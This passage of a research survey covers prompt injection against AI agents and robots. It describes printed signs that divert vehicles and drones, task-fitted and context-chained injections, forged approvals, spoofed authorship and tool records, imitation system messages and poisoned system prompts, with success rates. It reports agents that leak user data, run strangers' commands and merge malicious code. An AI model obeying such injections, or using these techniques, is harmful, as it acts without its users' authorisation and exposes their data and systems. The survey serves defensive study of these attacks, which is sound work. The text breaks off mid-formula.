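In tests with two robots, a notice could affect a robot that had never encountered it. The software chose actions for both robots in a single call to the model, which always listed the first robot's observations first. When the first robot encountered the notice, the second took hostile actions in all five runs. When the second robot encountered it, the first was never affected. In a repeat of the first condition, the notice affected the second robot in 60% of runs with a shared call and in none when each robot had its own call.

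The researchers then tried to bypass the separate calls. Eleven messages that conflicted with the second robot's task failed to make it take a hostile action. A twelfth, which presented the action as a way to protect the food the robot was moving, succeeded in one of five runs, after the robot had finished its own task. One success is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that an injection works better when it fits the agent's task.

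### Signs that a camera can read

Nagaraja and colleagues inserted their notices into the software as text, without using a camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used printed signs and a small robotic vehicle. A second vehicle blocked the way, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o chose to go forward in 4% of tests without a sign, 88% with a sign on the blocking vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. InternVL, an open model, made the same mistake in 17% of tests without a sign, 54% with a sign on the vehicle, and 42% with a sign beside the route.

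In one case, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward might cause a collision but recommended it anyway, because it took the attacker's sign as evidence that the way was safe. In a drone simulation, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but chose a hazardous roof in 92% of runs when a sign was placed there. The researchers used a computer search to find effective wording and colours, so this success rate applies to a well-prepared attacker. Improvised signs would probably work less often, and some that the researchers tried had no effect.

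Robots can't just ignore signs, because many are true and some prevent accidents. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with both helpful and misleading text. For example, an instruction to turn right might take a car round a roadblock or over a cliff. Models often left signs out of their plans even when they could read them. Models with better spatial perception used signs more, but they responded more to misleading signs than to helpful safety cues. Six existing defences also lost helpful information.

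### False facts and unauthorised missions

A planted message can divert a robot without giving it any instruction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, altered the written scene description that a planning model relies on, for example by giving an object a false property or location. They compared this with hostile commands that had the same aims. Averaged over three simulated environments, false facts led DeepSeek-V4-Pro to adopt the attacker's plan in 99% of cases, compared with 80% for commands. The robot then achieved the attacker's result in 46% of cases with false facts and 35% with commands. Many hostile plans failed for the same reasons as ordinary ones, such as a missing step or an object out of reach.

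GPT-5.6-luna was more resistant in one household simulator, where false facts changed the plan in 48% of cases and every competing attack stayed below 7%. The percentages cover only tasks that the robot could complete without interference, about a quarter of all tasks in one environment. They also apply only if the attacker has already altered the scene description. False information made a humanoid robot leave its route and walk towards a computer in a demonstration, but the researchers had written the description by hand. The warning sentence from the experiments with the can would probably offer little protection against false information, since it is a warning to distrust the operator's instructions and the false information comes from elsewhere.

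*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) considers actions that are physically safe but that the robot has not been authorized to take. In its example, a hospital robot is taking medicine to a nurses' station when it reads a notice that the station has closed and that deliveries should go to another. The new route is safe and the notice may be true, but the operator has not approved the change.

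In 240 trials, planning models proposed an unauthorised change of this general kind 109 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 18% of trials with fixed messages and 20% with messages that a second model revised after each response. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, did so in 83% and 60%, respectively. With fixed messages, Claude accepted a change to the object it was supposed to handle in all ten trials that tested this, but accepted only one change in the other 50 trials.

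A separate program compared each proposed action with a mission that the operator had digitally signed, and it rejected all 109. Chepuri and Srivastava describe these results as preliminary, and no robot moved in the trials. The program can enforce only what the mission specifies. In an early test, it allowed a robot to return to base because the mission omitted the condition that the battery had to be low. The robot looking for the red can might expose a similar gap. It has to turn to do its task, so a check of individual actions could approve every turn while the robot kept avoiding the can.

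## Injected requests that look like part of the task

An agent chooses each step based on everything it has read so far. If a planted request is relevant to the task, the agent may choose it over the legitimate next step. The request might look like a prerequisite, a correction, or a follow-up needed to finish the job properly. For example, an assistant arranging a plumber's visit might read that the customer has to pay a deposit before booking. Real plumbers sometimes ask for one, so the request doesn't openly contradict anything the user wanted.

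This explanation combines two claims, that injections succeed more often when they are relevant to the task and that they succeed because the agent detects no conflict with the user's goal. Experiments support the first claim better than the second, and they also show large effects that have little to do with either.

### Fitted and unrelated requests compared

*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) compares injected requests related to the user's task with unrelated ones that have the same harmful goal. The researchers tested two web-browsing agents running on GPT-4o. Browser-use picks one step at a time, based on the user's goal and a stored record of its progress. Agent-E has a planner that divides the task into steps and a separate component that carries them out. The attacker could not change the user's request or any web page, but could edit the agent's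 stored memory or plan, which some products keep on the user's device or with an outside company. The researchers call an edit to the plan a plan injection.

In 45 browsing tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside website. An unrelated injection simply added this step. A task-aligned injection connected this step to the subject of the task. A context-chained injection added intermediate steps, so that each seemed to follow from the one before. For example, a recipe search might lead to nearby restaurants that serve the dish, and then to the user's address.

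Browser-use sent the data in 19% of tasks with unrelated injections, 31% with task-aligned ones and 63% with context-chained ones. Agent-E sent it in 20.6% of tasks with task-aligned injections and 46% with context-chained ones. In a separate set of privacy tasks, Agent-E's rates were 0% for unrelated injections, 35.6% for task-aligned ones and 53.3% for context-chained ones.

The Browser-use results match the researchers' statement that context-chained injections succeed up to three times as often as unrelated ones. In the abstract, they instead give that figure for plan injections compared with injections placed in web pages.

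The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relevance, because a context-chained injection is also longer and asks for more steps. The percentages probably don't apply to indirect injection. After the researchers added two simple defences to Agent-E's prompts, injections in web pages mostly failed, but plan injections often still worked. An agent may give more weight to a step in its own plan than to text on a page.

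In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) put injections in the ordinary page content of copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They wrote persuasive text into fields that an outsider could control, such as a post or the location of a calendar event. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. This is much less serious than sending private data, although the page behind the link could contain further injections.

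Each of six models faced 630 combinations of task and injection. On average, 25% of the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 67% |

All six models date from 2025. Llama's low attack success rate may partly reflect incompetence, since it completed few tasks even without an attack.

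These injections did not mention the user's task. In a separate experiment, Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the text to mention it, for example by referring to the event the user had asked about. The success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. Because so little else changed, this is fairly direct evidence that relevance to the task makes an injection more effective. But it comes from only two tasks, and on the food-delivery task three of the six models were no more likely to click after the change. The researchers describe these as their two most vulnerable tasks, which is hard to reconcile with success rates so far below the 25% average before the change. They also warn against generalising from such a small sample.

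Chang and colleagues' rewritten office attacks and Ma and colleagues' tailored pop-ups also succeeded more often, in similarly small tests.

### Detours on long browsing tasks

*WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied injected requests that present the attacker's goal as a prerequisite for the user's task. The attack spreads its text over several pages and directs the agent back to the user's task once the attacker's goal is done, whereas most earlier attacks placed all their text at one point and tried to replace the user's task. The main test agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and had to navigate up to ten steps through a website to find an answer. The attacker could edit some of the pages and knew the general kind of task, but not the exact request.

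On the longest tasks with one set of attacker goals, WebTrap succeeded 66.67% of the time, compared with 58.33% for the best of six earlier attacks. That is a difference of only two of the 24 tasks, although the earlier attack had the advantage of knowing the user's exact request. WebTrap had a larger lead in getting the agent to complete both the attacker's goal and the user's, which a user is less likely to notice. It did this in 47.62% of runs on the longest tasks, compared with 17.46% for the best earlier attack. In a similar test where the agent moved through folders, WebTrap leaked data in 5 of 20 runs, while four earlier attacks never did.

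The researchers then removed parts of the attack to see how much each contributed. Success fell from 66.67% to 50.00% without the procedure that fitted the text to each page. That procedure also made the text resemble a system instruction, so the drop can't be attributed to relevance alone. Removing any one of the stages reduced success by 29 to 54 percentage points. Dividing the detour into small steps therefore seems to have mattered more than fitting the text to the page.

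### Which part of the task the attack changes

An attacker can also corrupt the user's task without adding a second task. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, call this task tampering. They built 90 test cases in a simulated office, software project and online marketplace. In one, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and base the refund on the order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer has submitted evidence intended to raise the refund to $1,074.99.

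Within each case, the researchers kept the harmful outcome the same and varied which of the agent's beliefs the planted text targeted. The table gives average success rates for five models without a defence.

| Targeted belief | Planted text in the refund case | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Cites a false refund policy | 21.2% |
| Available actions | Claims that the system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% |
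| Current state | Misstates the authorised total | 18.6% |
| Objective | Asks for the larger refund | 15.0% |
| Consequences | Predicts a payment dispute if the refund is smaller | 13.7% |
| Meaning of an observation | Claims that the recorded price leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% |

Inventing a rule to justify the harmful outcome worked better than just asking for it. Like a forged approval, an invented rule claims authority that the attacker lacks. Attacks that combined several reasons succeeded 21.8% of the time, hardly more than a false rule alone. Over all attacks, success rates ranged from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1, and varied more between models than between the six targets.

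The benchmark also suggests that injections are easier to recognise when they visibly conflict with the task. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled a sample of runs by GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among the runs in which the agent explicitly resisted a planted request for a different objective, GLM-5 identified the request as manipulation 37.5% of the time and Sonnet 69.2%. Both models identified manipulation least often when they resisted text that misstated the current state or the meaning of an observation. In tests with the same two models, a filter designed to remove injections completely removed 78–85% of attacks on the objective, but only 26–34% of attacks on the current state or the meaning of an observation.

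Text that asks for a different outcome is therefore easier to recognise as an attack than a false statement about the task. False claims about what an observation means were among the hardest for the filter to catch, but they had the lowest success rate. Agents also avoided many attacks without any sign of noticing them. GLM-5 showed no observable reaction to the planted text in 61.5% of the labelled runs and may have just used the correct record.

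Zhang and colleagues did not test injected requests that were unrelated to the task, so their results can't show how much relevance helps an attacker. Each user request also settled the disputed decision or named a record or procedure that would settle it. Without that guidance, agents would probably find the false claims harder to reject.

In the plan-injection experiments, attacks succeeded more often on questions of opinion than on factual questions. When the additions to Agent-E's plan were related to the task, the agent gave the attacker's answer to 94.7% of opinion questions and 18.7% of factual ones. When they were unrelated, the rates were 70.7% and 0%. This seems to be because the agent can look up facts that contradict the attacker's answer.

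### Wording and page design

If injections work mainly by avoiding conflict with earlier instructions, open commands to ignore those instructions should do poorly. They did in Korgul and colleagues' persuasion tests on copied websites, which used five manipulation techniques equally often. Open override commands succeeded in 110 of 756 runs (15%), while the other four techniques succeeded in 20–31%.

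The type of persuasion mattered too. Text claiming that other people had already complied succeeded in 32% of runs, and text appealing to a shared identity in 18%. None of this text was tailored to the task.

An unrelated request can also be more effective when it sounds urgent. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 181 tasks with indirect injections, using fixed templates for the planted text. One template told the agent to ignore its instructions, and another presented the request as important. For Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, the rate of unsafe outcomes was 0.6% with the "ignore" template and 24.9% with the "important" one. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 7.2% and 39.2%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at or below 0.6% with both.

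Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested four ways of presenting the same harmful action to GPT-4o-mini, with 20 trials each. Assigning the agent a new role succeeded in 75% of trials, claiming authority in 60%, describing the action as helpful to the user in 55%, and making a plain request in 25%. The "helpful" version resembled a natural follow-up because it presented the action as a way to give a more complete response, but it did no better than an open claim of authority.

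Rashidi compared each version only with the authority version, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The plain request came closest, with p = 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The largest gap was between the new role, with 15 successes, and the plain request, with 5. The same test gives p ≈ 0.004 for that pair, but choosing the largest gap after seeing the results exaggerates its significance. The gap is still a good reason to repeat the experiment with more trials.

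The design of the page had an even larger effect in some tests. Korgul and colleagues attached the same 35 injections to either a button or a link in one email task. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked the button in 66% of tests and the link in 9%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-OSS-120B each clicked the button in 46% and the link in 6%. The request was equally relevant in both versions, so relevance can't explain the difference, and the experiment doesn't show what does.

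### Surrounding text and position

Placing an injection within legitimate material can make it less effective. Li and colleagues placed the "important" template either within material the agent needed for its task or on its own. For three Qwen models, unsafe outcomes were less common when the task material was present.

| Model | With task material | Without task material |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.9% | 34.8% |
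| Qwen3.5-122B | 21.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 27.1% | 37.0% |

This result is consistent with the experiments on tailoring, because the template stayed the same and only its surroundings changed. It may also support the idea that possible next steps compete. Without the task material, the agent lacked the information to do the user's task, so it had few alternatives to following the injection. Li and colleagues describe the effect as dilution, but they did not test which explanation is right. For an attacker, a comment on a genuine page may therefore be less effective than control of the whole page, though also less conspicuous.

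An injection also has to be somewhere the agent will read. On the copy of LinkedIn, a user asked whether a job candidate was allowed to work in the European Union, which candidates state in the "About" section of their profile. For three open models, injections in that section succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 4% for injections in a random post. When the user told the agent to check the "About" section, the rates were 59% and 1%. Injections that fit the task may therefore succeed more often partly because they are where the agent looks.

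Rashidi measured the effect of position more directly by placing an injection in one of the first five tool results. GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate fell from 60% in the first position to 0% in the fourth and fifth, mainly because the agent often finished before reaching the injection. The table separates these cases, using the number of tool calls to estimate whether the agent had reached the injection.

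| Position of the injection | Trials in which the agent reached it | Successful attacks | Success rate over all 20 trials | Success rate once reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Every scenario used a sequence of three tools, so an agent did not need to reach the fourth or fifth position. The success rate also fell in trials where the agent did reach the injection, but these were too few to show whether agents become more resistant as they work.

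Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow any of the injections in the same tests. When the injection was in the first tool result, the model called no tools in 9 of 20 trials and did not follow the injection in the other 11.

The *WebTrap* experiments showed the opposite pattern, with attack success rising from 55% on six-step tasks to 71% on ten-step tasks. These agents had to keep browsing to find the answer, and the attack began on the page they visited most often across tasks, so they were less likely to finish before encountering it. The two studies also varied different things, since Rashidi moved the injection and Liu and colleagues lengthened the task.

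To test the effect of length, Liu and colleagues gave the agent invented browsing histories, some on the right path and some on a wrong one. With longer histories, the agent was more likely to stay on its path, right or wrong, and also more likely to judge a correct path to be wrong. The researchers suggest that the attack exploits both tendencies. This is plausible, but they measured the tendencies separately from the attacks and did not show that the tendencies make the attacks succeed.

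### What happens inside the model

The experiments with fitted requests measure what agents do, and leave open why relevance would change a model's choice. One possible explanation is competition for attention. Each time a language model computes a new token, its attention mechanism combines information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. In simplified form, the weight on token i is

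wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is a score for how well that token matches what the current computation needs. The weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to injected text leaves less for the user's request. Text about the current task might receive higher scores and so compete more successfully.

This account is still a conjecture when applied to fitted requests. A model calculates many sets of attention weights in each layer, and a large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large influence on the answer. Patlan and colleagues compared the meanings of their injections numerically and found that the context-chained ones were similar to both the user's task and the attacker's goal. But that comparison describes the text, not how the agent processed it.

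Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, intervened inside models to find where compliance with an injection could be reversed. They used five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the model played a customer service agent and received messages that tried to make it abandon that role. A model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes on a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each layer ℓ, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompt over runs in which the model had resisted an attack. They then took a run in which the model had complied and replaced its hidden state with that average:

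h⁽ℓ⁾ → μ⁽ℓ⁾(resistant).

They counted the run as flipped if the model now resisted. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, replacements in the first half had little effect, while a replacement at layer 24 flipped about 90% of runs. The other models also responded mainly to changes in their later layers. A simple classifier could detect an attack from the first layer onwards, so the information was present many layers before a replacement could reliably change the outcome.

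Replacing only the output of layer 24's attention mechanism flipped 21.4% of runs, so most of the relevant signal had come from earlier layers, and the model may not make the decision at layer 24. The attention account could still be right about those earlier layers.

Some of the attacks hid their instructions in plausible stories or role-play. The model's hidden states for these disguised attacks differed from those for open attacks from the first layer. Replacing them at layer 30 with the average from open attacks that the model resisted flipped the outcome in 96.5% of runs, compared with 42.1% when the average came from harmless questions. Disguised and open attacks may therefore depend on similar processing late in the model. However, a disguised attack does not necessarily fit the user's task, and Wen and colleagues did not compare requests that fit the task with unrelated ones.

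The results were weaker for indirect injection. The researchers put instructions inside simulated search results on 300 topics, and Qwen3-4B complied in 150 of 600 tests. Replacing its hidden state stopped compliance in at most 43.3% of the compliant runs, and a random change of the same size did equally well. In a separate pilot with 44 compliant runs, hidden states from resisted direct attacks stopped compliance in 95.5%. The researchers think the variety of topics blurred the average in the larger test. The two percentages come from different sets of prompts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of hidden states.

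Wen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B as an agent on tasks with poisoned tool results. The model took the attacker's action in 36 of 62 cases from one benchmark and 10 of 24 from another. The researchers then replaced the hidden state at one token, either at the end of the prompt or where the model began the harmful action. This worked no better than a random change at any layer. They suggest that an agent's decision is spread over several generated tokens, but they have not yet tested this by changing several at once.

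## False claims about who wrote or approved something

An injection can also work by giving the agent false information about who wrote a message, what the user has permitted or what has already happened. If the agent treats this information as true when it chooses an action, it can reason normally and still do the wrong thing. For example, an assistant that pays only the bills its user has approved will pay an attacker's bill if it accepts a forged approval.

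*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* gives the example of a help-desk agent investigating why a user named Bob can't log in. The agent reads a support log entry, sent from a spoofed address, that describes Bob as a verified administrator who needs wider access. The agent grants the access and records in its memory that Bob is an administrator. In a later session, the agent gives Bob's requests extra trust because of that record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the general problem as untrusted text becoming trusted once it is in memory, so that later sessions inherit a permission that no person granted.

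*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) measured how agents act on false records when there is no attacker. One model kept a memory of who was allowed to do what, and a second model acted on it without access to the original messages. In one case, a buyer could spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier, and a later message limited this to lunches. An accounting record then listed the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. That record could not grant permission, but the first model copied the wider category into the memory, so an order for $6,000 of refreshments appeared to be authorised.

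When the memory wrongly recorded a permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. The researchers had selected acting models that made no mistakes with a correct memory, and correcting the false entries almost eliminated the unauthorised actions. So the false record was enough to cause the failure without any fault in the later reasoning. But the acting models had nothing to check the memory against, so an agent with access to the original messages might do better.

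### Contextual integrity

To describe what an attacker can falsify, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, the norms of a setting determine whether it is appropriate to pass on information. For example, a doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe each flow of information: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle, which is the condition that permits the flow, such as consent or a legal duty.

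Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise new messages. One message, apparently from the plumber, asks for a reply saying whether anyone will be home on Tuesday.

| Parameter | Value in this case | How the email could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The plumber, who requests the reply | A stranger is using the plumber's name |
| Receiver | The plumber, who would get the reply | The reply would go to somebody else |
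| Subject | The user, whose movements the reply would reveal | The house is actually a tenant's home |
| Information type | Whether the house will be empty | The email describes the reply as a mere acknowledgement |
| Transmission principle | The user asked only for a summary, which doesn't authorise a reply | The email claims that the user has already agreed to a reply |

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) states that a flow of information respects contextual integrity only if all five parameters fit the norms of the setting. Even if the plumber is genuine, the assistant should not reply, because the user asked only for a summary. If the user had asked the assistant to arrange the visit, it should reply to the same email.

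Nissenbaum's theory is about information, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply it to any action an agent takes. They treat an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whatever it affects. The transmission principle corresponds to the user's delegation. After identifying the five parameters, the agent still has to judge whether the action is legitimate, considering the interests of the people affected and the purpose of the setting. An attacker can therefore falsify a parameter, or falsify none and argue that the action would help the user, for example because an important client is about to leave.

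The extension is imprecise in places. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian count an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions as a false claim of authorisation, even though it may not mention anyone's approval. If the framework can describe every injection this way, it is more useful as a checklist than as an explanation of why some injections work. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent may work across several settings at once, whose norms are hard to identify in advance. Researchers still disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory for agents.

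### An attacker that revises its emails

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant whose user had authorised it only to read emails. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the assistant's system prompt and wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message anyway. Another model judged each response and gave feedback, which the attacker used to revise the email. The attacker had three separate series of up to 15 attempts at each of 150 scenarios, and a series ended as soon as the assistant sent anything.

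When the assistant also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unoptimised emails. It succeeded mainly because the assistant wrongly attributed the attacker's claims of permission to the user.

The comparison favours the revised emails, because the attacker had up to 45 attempts per scenario and each original email had only one. But repetition explains only part of the difference, since the attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The weakness is not specific to Claude, as the best emails also worked on other models without further adaptation. The success rate was highest on Gemini 3 Pro, at 92.6%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 89.3% and GPT-5.4 at 63.3%.

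Other conditions of the experiment also helped the attacker. The attacker did not have to guess the system prompt, as a real attacker might. The prompt told the assistant to send emails directly whenever appropriate and not to ask the user first, which ruled out the safest response to a doubtful claim. An attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email, even a routine confirmation, and agents might be more careful about a large payment.

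In a second test, the attacker was supposed to appeal to values and interests, such as the harm a delay would cause, without inventing any permission. These appeals rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had a 79.0% success rate on GPT-5.2. However, the attacker did not reliably follow the rule, and some of the successful emails still claimed that the user had agreed, so the researchers treat this test as qualitative.

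The difference between the two tests on Claude is hard to interpret because the system prompt also changed. In the second test, it included an instruction to check with the user when it was unclear whether to send. Some of Claude's resistance may have come from that instruction rather than from the weakness of the arguments.

### Identity, truth and permission

If agents could verify who wrote a message, they could reject statements falsely attributed to the user, but they would still know only who sent it. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) separates three questions: who is communicating, whether the evidence supports their claims, and whether the user has permitted the action they want.

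Boots tested the third question with two agents working on a fictional briefing. The first agent had agreed to help check a document. The second later asked it to release the document outside the organisation, which the user had not authorised. When the second agent cited the earlier agreement as a reason to continue, the first tried to release the document in 96.7% of runs, compared with 43.3% when the second made the same request without citing the agreement.

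The earlier agreement was real in both versions, so checking the second agent's identity or the conversation history would not have revealed a forgery. The misleading part was the suggestion that an agreement to check a document also covered its release. Both figures come from Qwen3-4B, a very small model, and larger models may track permissions better.

A verified author can also make false statements. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes a test in which a model checked a valid digital signature and then cited it as a reason to believe a false claim about a third party. A shop's signature on a product page can prove only that the shop wrote it, so the page could still be wrong about a competitor.

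### Agent data injection

Agents also rely on information such as who sent a message, who wrote a comment and which tools have run. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that forge this kind of information. The paper divides an agent's data into trusted data, which the agent or its tools generate, and untrusted data, which outsiders can influence. In an email, the sender field counts as trusted data and the body as untrusted data.

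Let I be the instructions from the system prompt and the user, and let D_A be text that the attacker adds to the untrusted data. The symbol ‖ means that one piece of text is embedded in another. In a successful instruction injection, the model responds almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U)).

In a successful agent data injection, it responds almost as if the attacker's text were trusted data:

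LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U)).

The left-hand sides are the same because the attacker can write in the same places in both cases, such as an email or a product review. The attacker can't edit the system prompt, the user's request or the tools. In a data injection, the agent continues with the user's task using false information, so the attacker doesn't need to give it any orders. The attack is possible because a language model infers where one record ends and the next begins, and can get these boundaries wrong, whereas conventional software follows exact rules.

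Choi and colleagues demonstrated three such attacks on real products.

| Forged information | User's task | Result | Affected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identifier of a button | Summarise product reviews | The agent clicks a different button, such as one that buys the product | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser |
| The author of a comment | Apply a fix recommended by a software project's maintainer | The agent runs a stranger's command | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
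| The record of a tool call | Review a proposed code change and merge it if it is safe | The agent merges malicious code without examining it | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |

In the second attack, the user had sensibly limited the agent to the maintainer's advice, and the agent followed that rule but misidentified the maintainer. The first attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict. Choi and colleagues reported the weaknesses before submitting the paper, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them, so the products may have changed since.

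The researchers measured success rates on an agent running GPT-5.2 in the AgentDojo test environment. Of 108 data injections, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 instruction injections. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two methods, because the instruction injections were an existing set and the data injections were new attacks aimed at a known weakness. Still, the results show that a model can resist familiar malicious instructions and be easy to mislead with forged data.

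The researchers also tested six models on simple questions about data, such as who wrote the first comment. When shown forged information, the models gave the attacker's answer in 31–43% of cases with structured records and 33–100% with descriptions of web pages. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors.

Defences that look for hostile instructions caught few of the data injections. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter from Meta, detected 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections. Another program, which checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, referred 14 of the 108 data injections to a human reviewer but gave the right reason for only one. Its poor result is unsurprising, since the agent was still doing what the user had asked.

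Adding random labels to the names of data fields reduced the attack success rate to 28.7% and lowered utility from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a total. Strictly tracking where each piece of data came from stopped every attack but lowered utility to 36.5%.

Asking the user for approval may not help if the request repeats the agent's mistake. The coding agents asked before running commands, but the reasons they gave relied on the forged information. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without saying which element it would click.

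*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this problem with 15 language models acting as approvers. A user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker had already compromised, added a hidden recipient and left it out of its description of the action. All 15 models approved the email from this description alone, and all 15 refused when separate software displayed the actual recipients. This was a single example, but it shows how much an approver depends on accurate information.

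### Text that imitates a system message

An attacker can also make part of an observation look like a system message by copying the labels or layout that mark standing instructions. In terms of contextual integrity, this misleads the agent about the sender. The real system prompt is unchanged, and the imitation is still only part of an email or web page.

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) distinguish claims of authority in ordinary prose from text that imitates a trusted format. An email signed by a supposed administrator is an example of the first, and a fake system message is an example of the second.

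Attackers imitated trusted formats in 76% of 4,000 attack templates from a public competition, compared with 35% of 4,663 templates from standard test collections. These figures also cover other imitations, including forged tool results and invented conversation turns. Persuasion in prose was also more common in the competition, at 67% against 29%. The entrants could see how an email assistant's defences responded and adapt their attacks, which may explain the difference. These percentages count attempts, and only about 2% of submissions to this competition and one other achieved their goal.

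Ye and colleagues' probes of role markers suggest that a false label can affect how a model processes text. They took users' messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool results. In four open models, the probes' average probability that the text came from a user was still 76–88%. In a separate test, they put the same harmful command in 212 surroundings. Surroundings that included a plain statement that the command came from the user made up 24% of the total, but all of the 5% with the highest probability of coming from a user.

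The results for system messages were different. The probability that text was a system message fell steadily with its distance from the start of the context, and inserting system markers made no difference. An imitation system message in a late tool result may therefore not register as one, and if it works, it may work for another reason, such as registering as a message from the user. These measurements come from open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and don't show that imitation is harmless. Damianakis and Psounis cite research in which fake markers in tool results overrode the intended order of authority.

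Changing the real system prompt requires access that someone who writes a web page doesn't normally have. Someone who controls the agent's configuration could change it deliberately, or a developer could add a bad instruction by mistake. The instruction would then appear at the start of every session, with the authority that the model's training gives to that position. Comparing the prompt in use with an approved copy would reveal the change, but it wouldn't detect text on a web page that imitates the system prompt. Better tracking of sources would help only with the imitation, because a bad instruction in the real system prompt does come from the source the agent is supposed to trust.

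## How a misleading system prompt makes an injection more likely to work

A false statement in the real system prompt can do harm by itself, and it might also help an injection that arrives by another route. Suppose an email assistant reads a message from a plumber asking for a deposit to be paid into a new account. The assistant might normally check with the user, but not if its developer has written in the system prompt that messages from suppliers are always genuine. This prompt misleads the agent about whom to trust. Other misleading prompts give the agent a false or overly broad idea of what it may do.

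There is good evidence that the system prompt affects how an agent responds to hostile material, but much less on whether a misleading prompt and an injection together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

### Four kinds of misleading system prompt

A system prompt can mislead an agent because an attacker has altered it, or because an honest developer granted the agent too much permission, left out a limit, or described an unreliable source as trustworthy.

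| Problem with the prompt | Example for an email assistant | Injection that it might help |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker has altered it | A downloaded prompt includes an extra line naming a stranger's company as an approved supplier | An invoice from that company |
| It grants too much | The assistant may pay any bill, although the user wants only regular bills paid | A bill for something nobody ordered |
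| It omits a boundary | The assistant may act on colleagues' requests, with no rule about outsiders | An outsider's request that a colleague has forwarded |
| It wrongly vouches for a source | Every message from the company's own domain counts as verified | A message from a hijacked company account |

An attacker needs access to the system prompt only to alter it. The other three problems are ordinary mistakes, which an attacker may exploit without seeing the prompt.

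Different flaws in a system prompt call for different checks. Comparing the prompt with an approved copy exposes tampering but would not catch a mistake in the approved copy. A reviewer can spot an overbroad permission by reading the prompt, but has no text to flag when a limit is missing. A false statement about a source may look reasonable until somebody investigates the source.

### Prompts that an attacker has altered

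Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, give a formal definition of this attack. Let sᵗ be the original system prompt, sᵖ the poisoned one, and f(s, x) the model's response to user prompt x under system prompt s. Poisoning has occurred if there is a non-empty set X of user prompts such that

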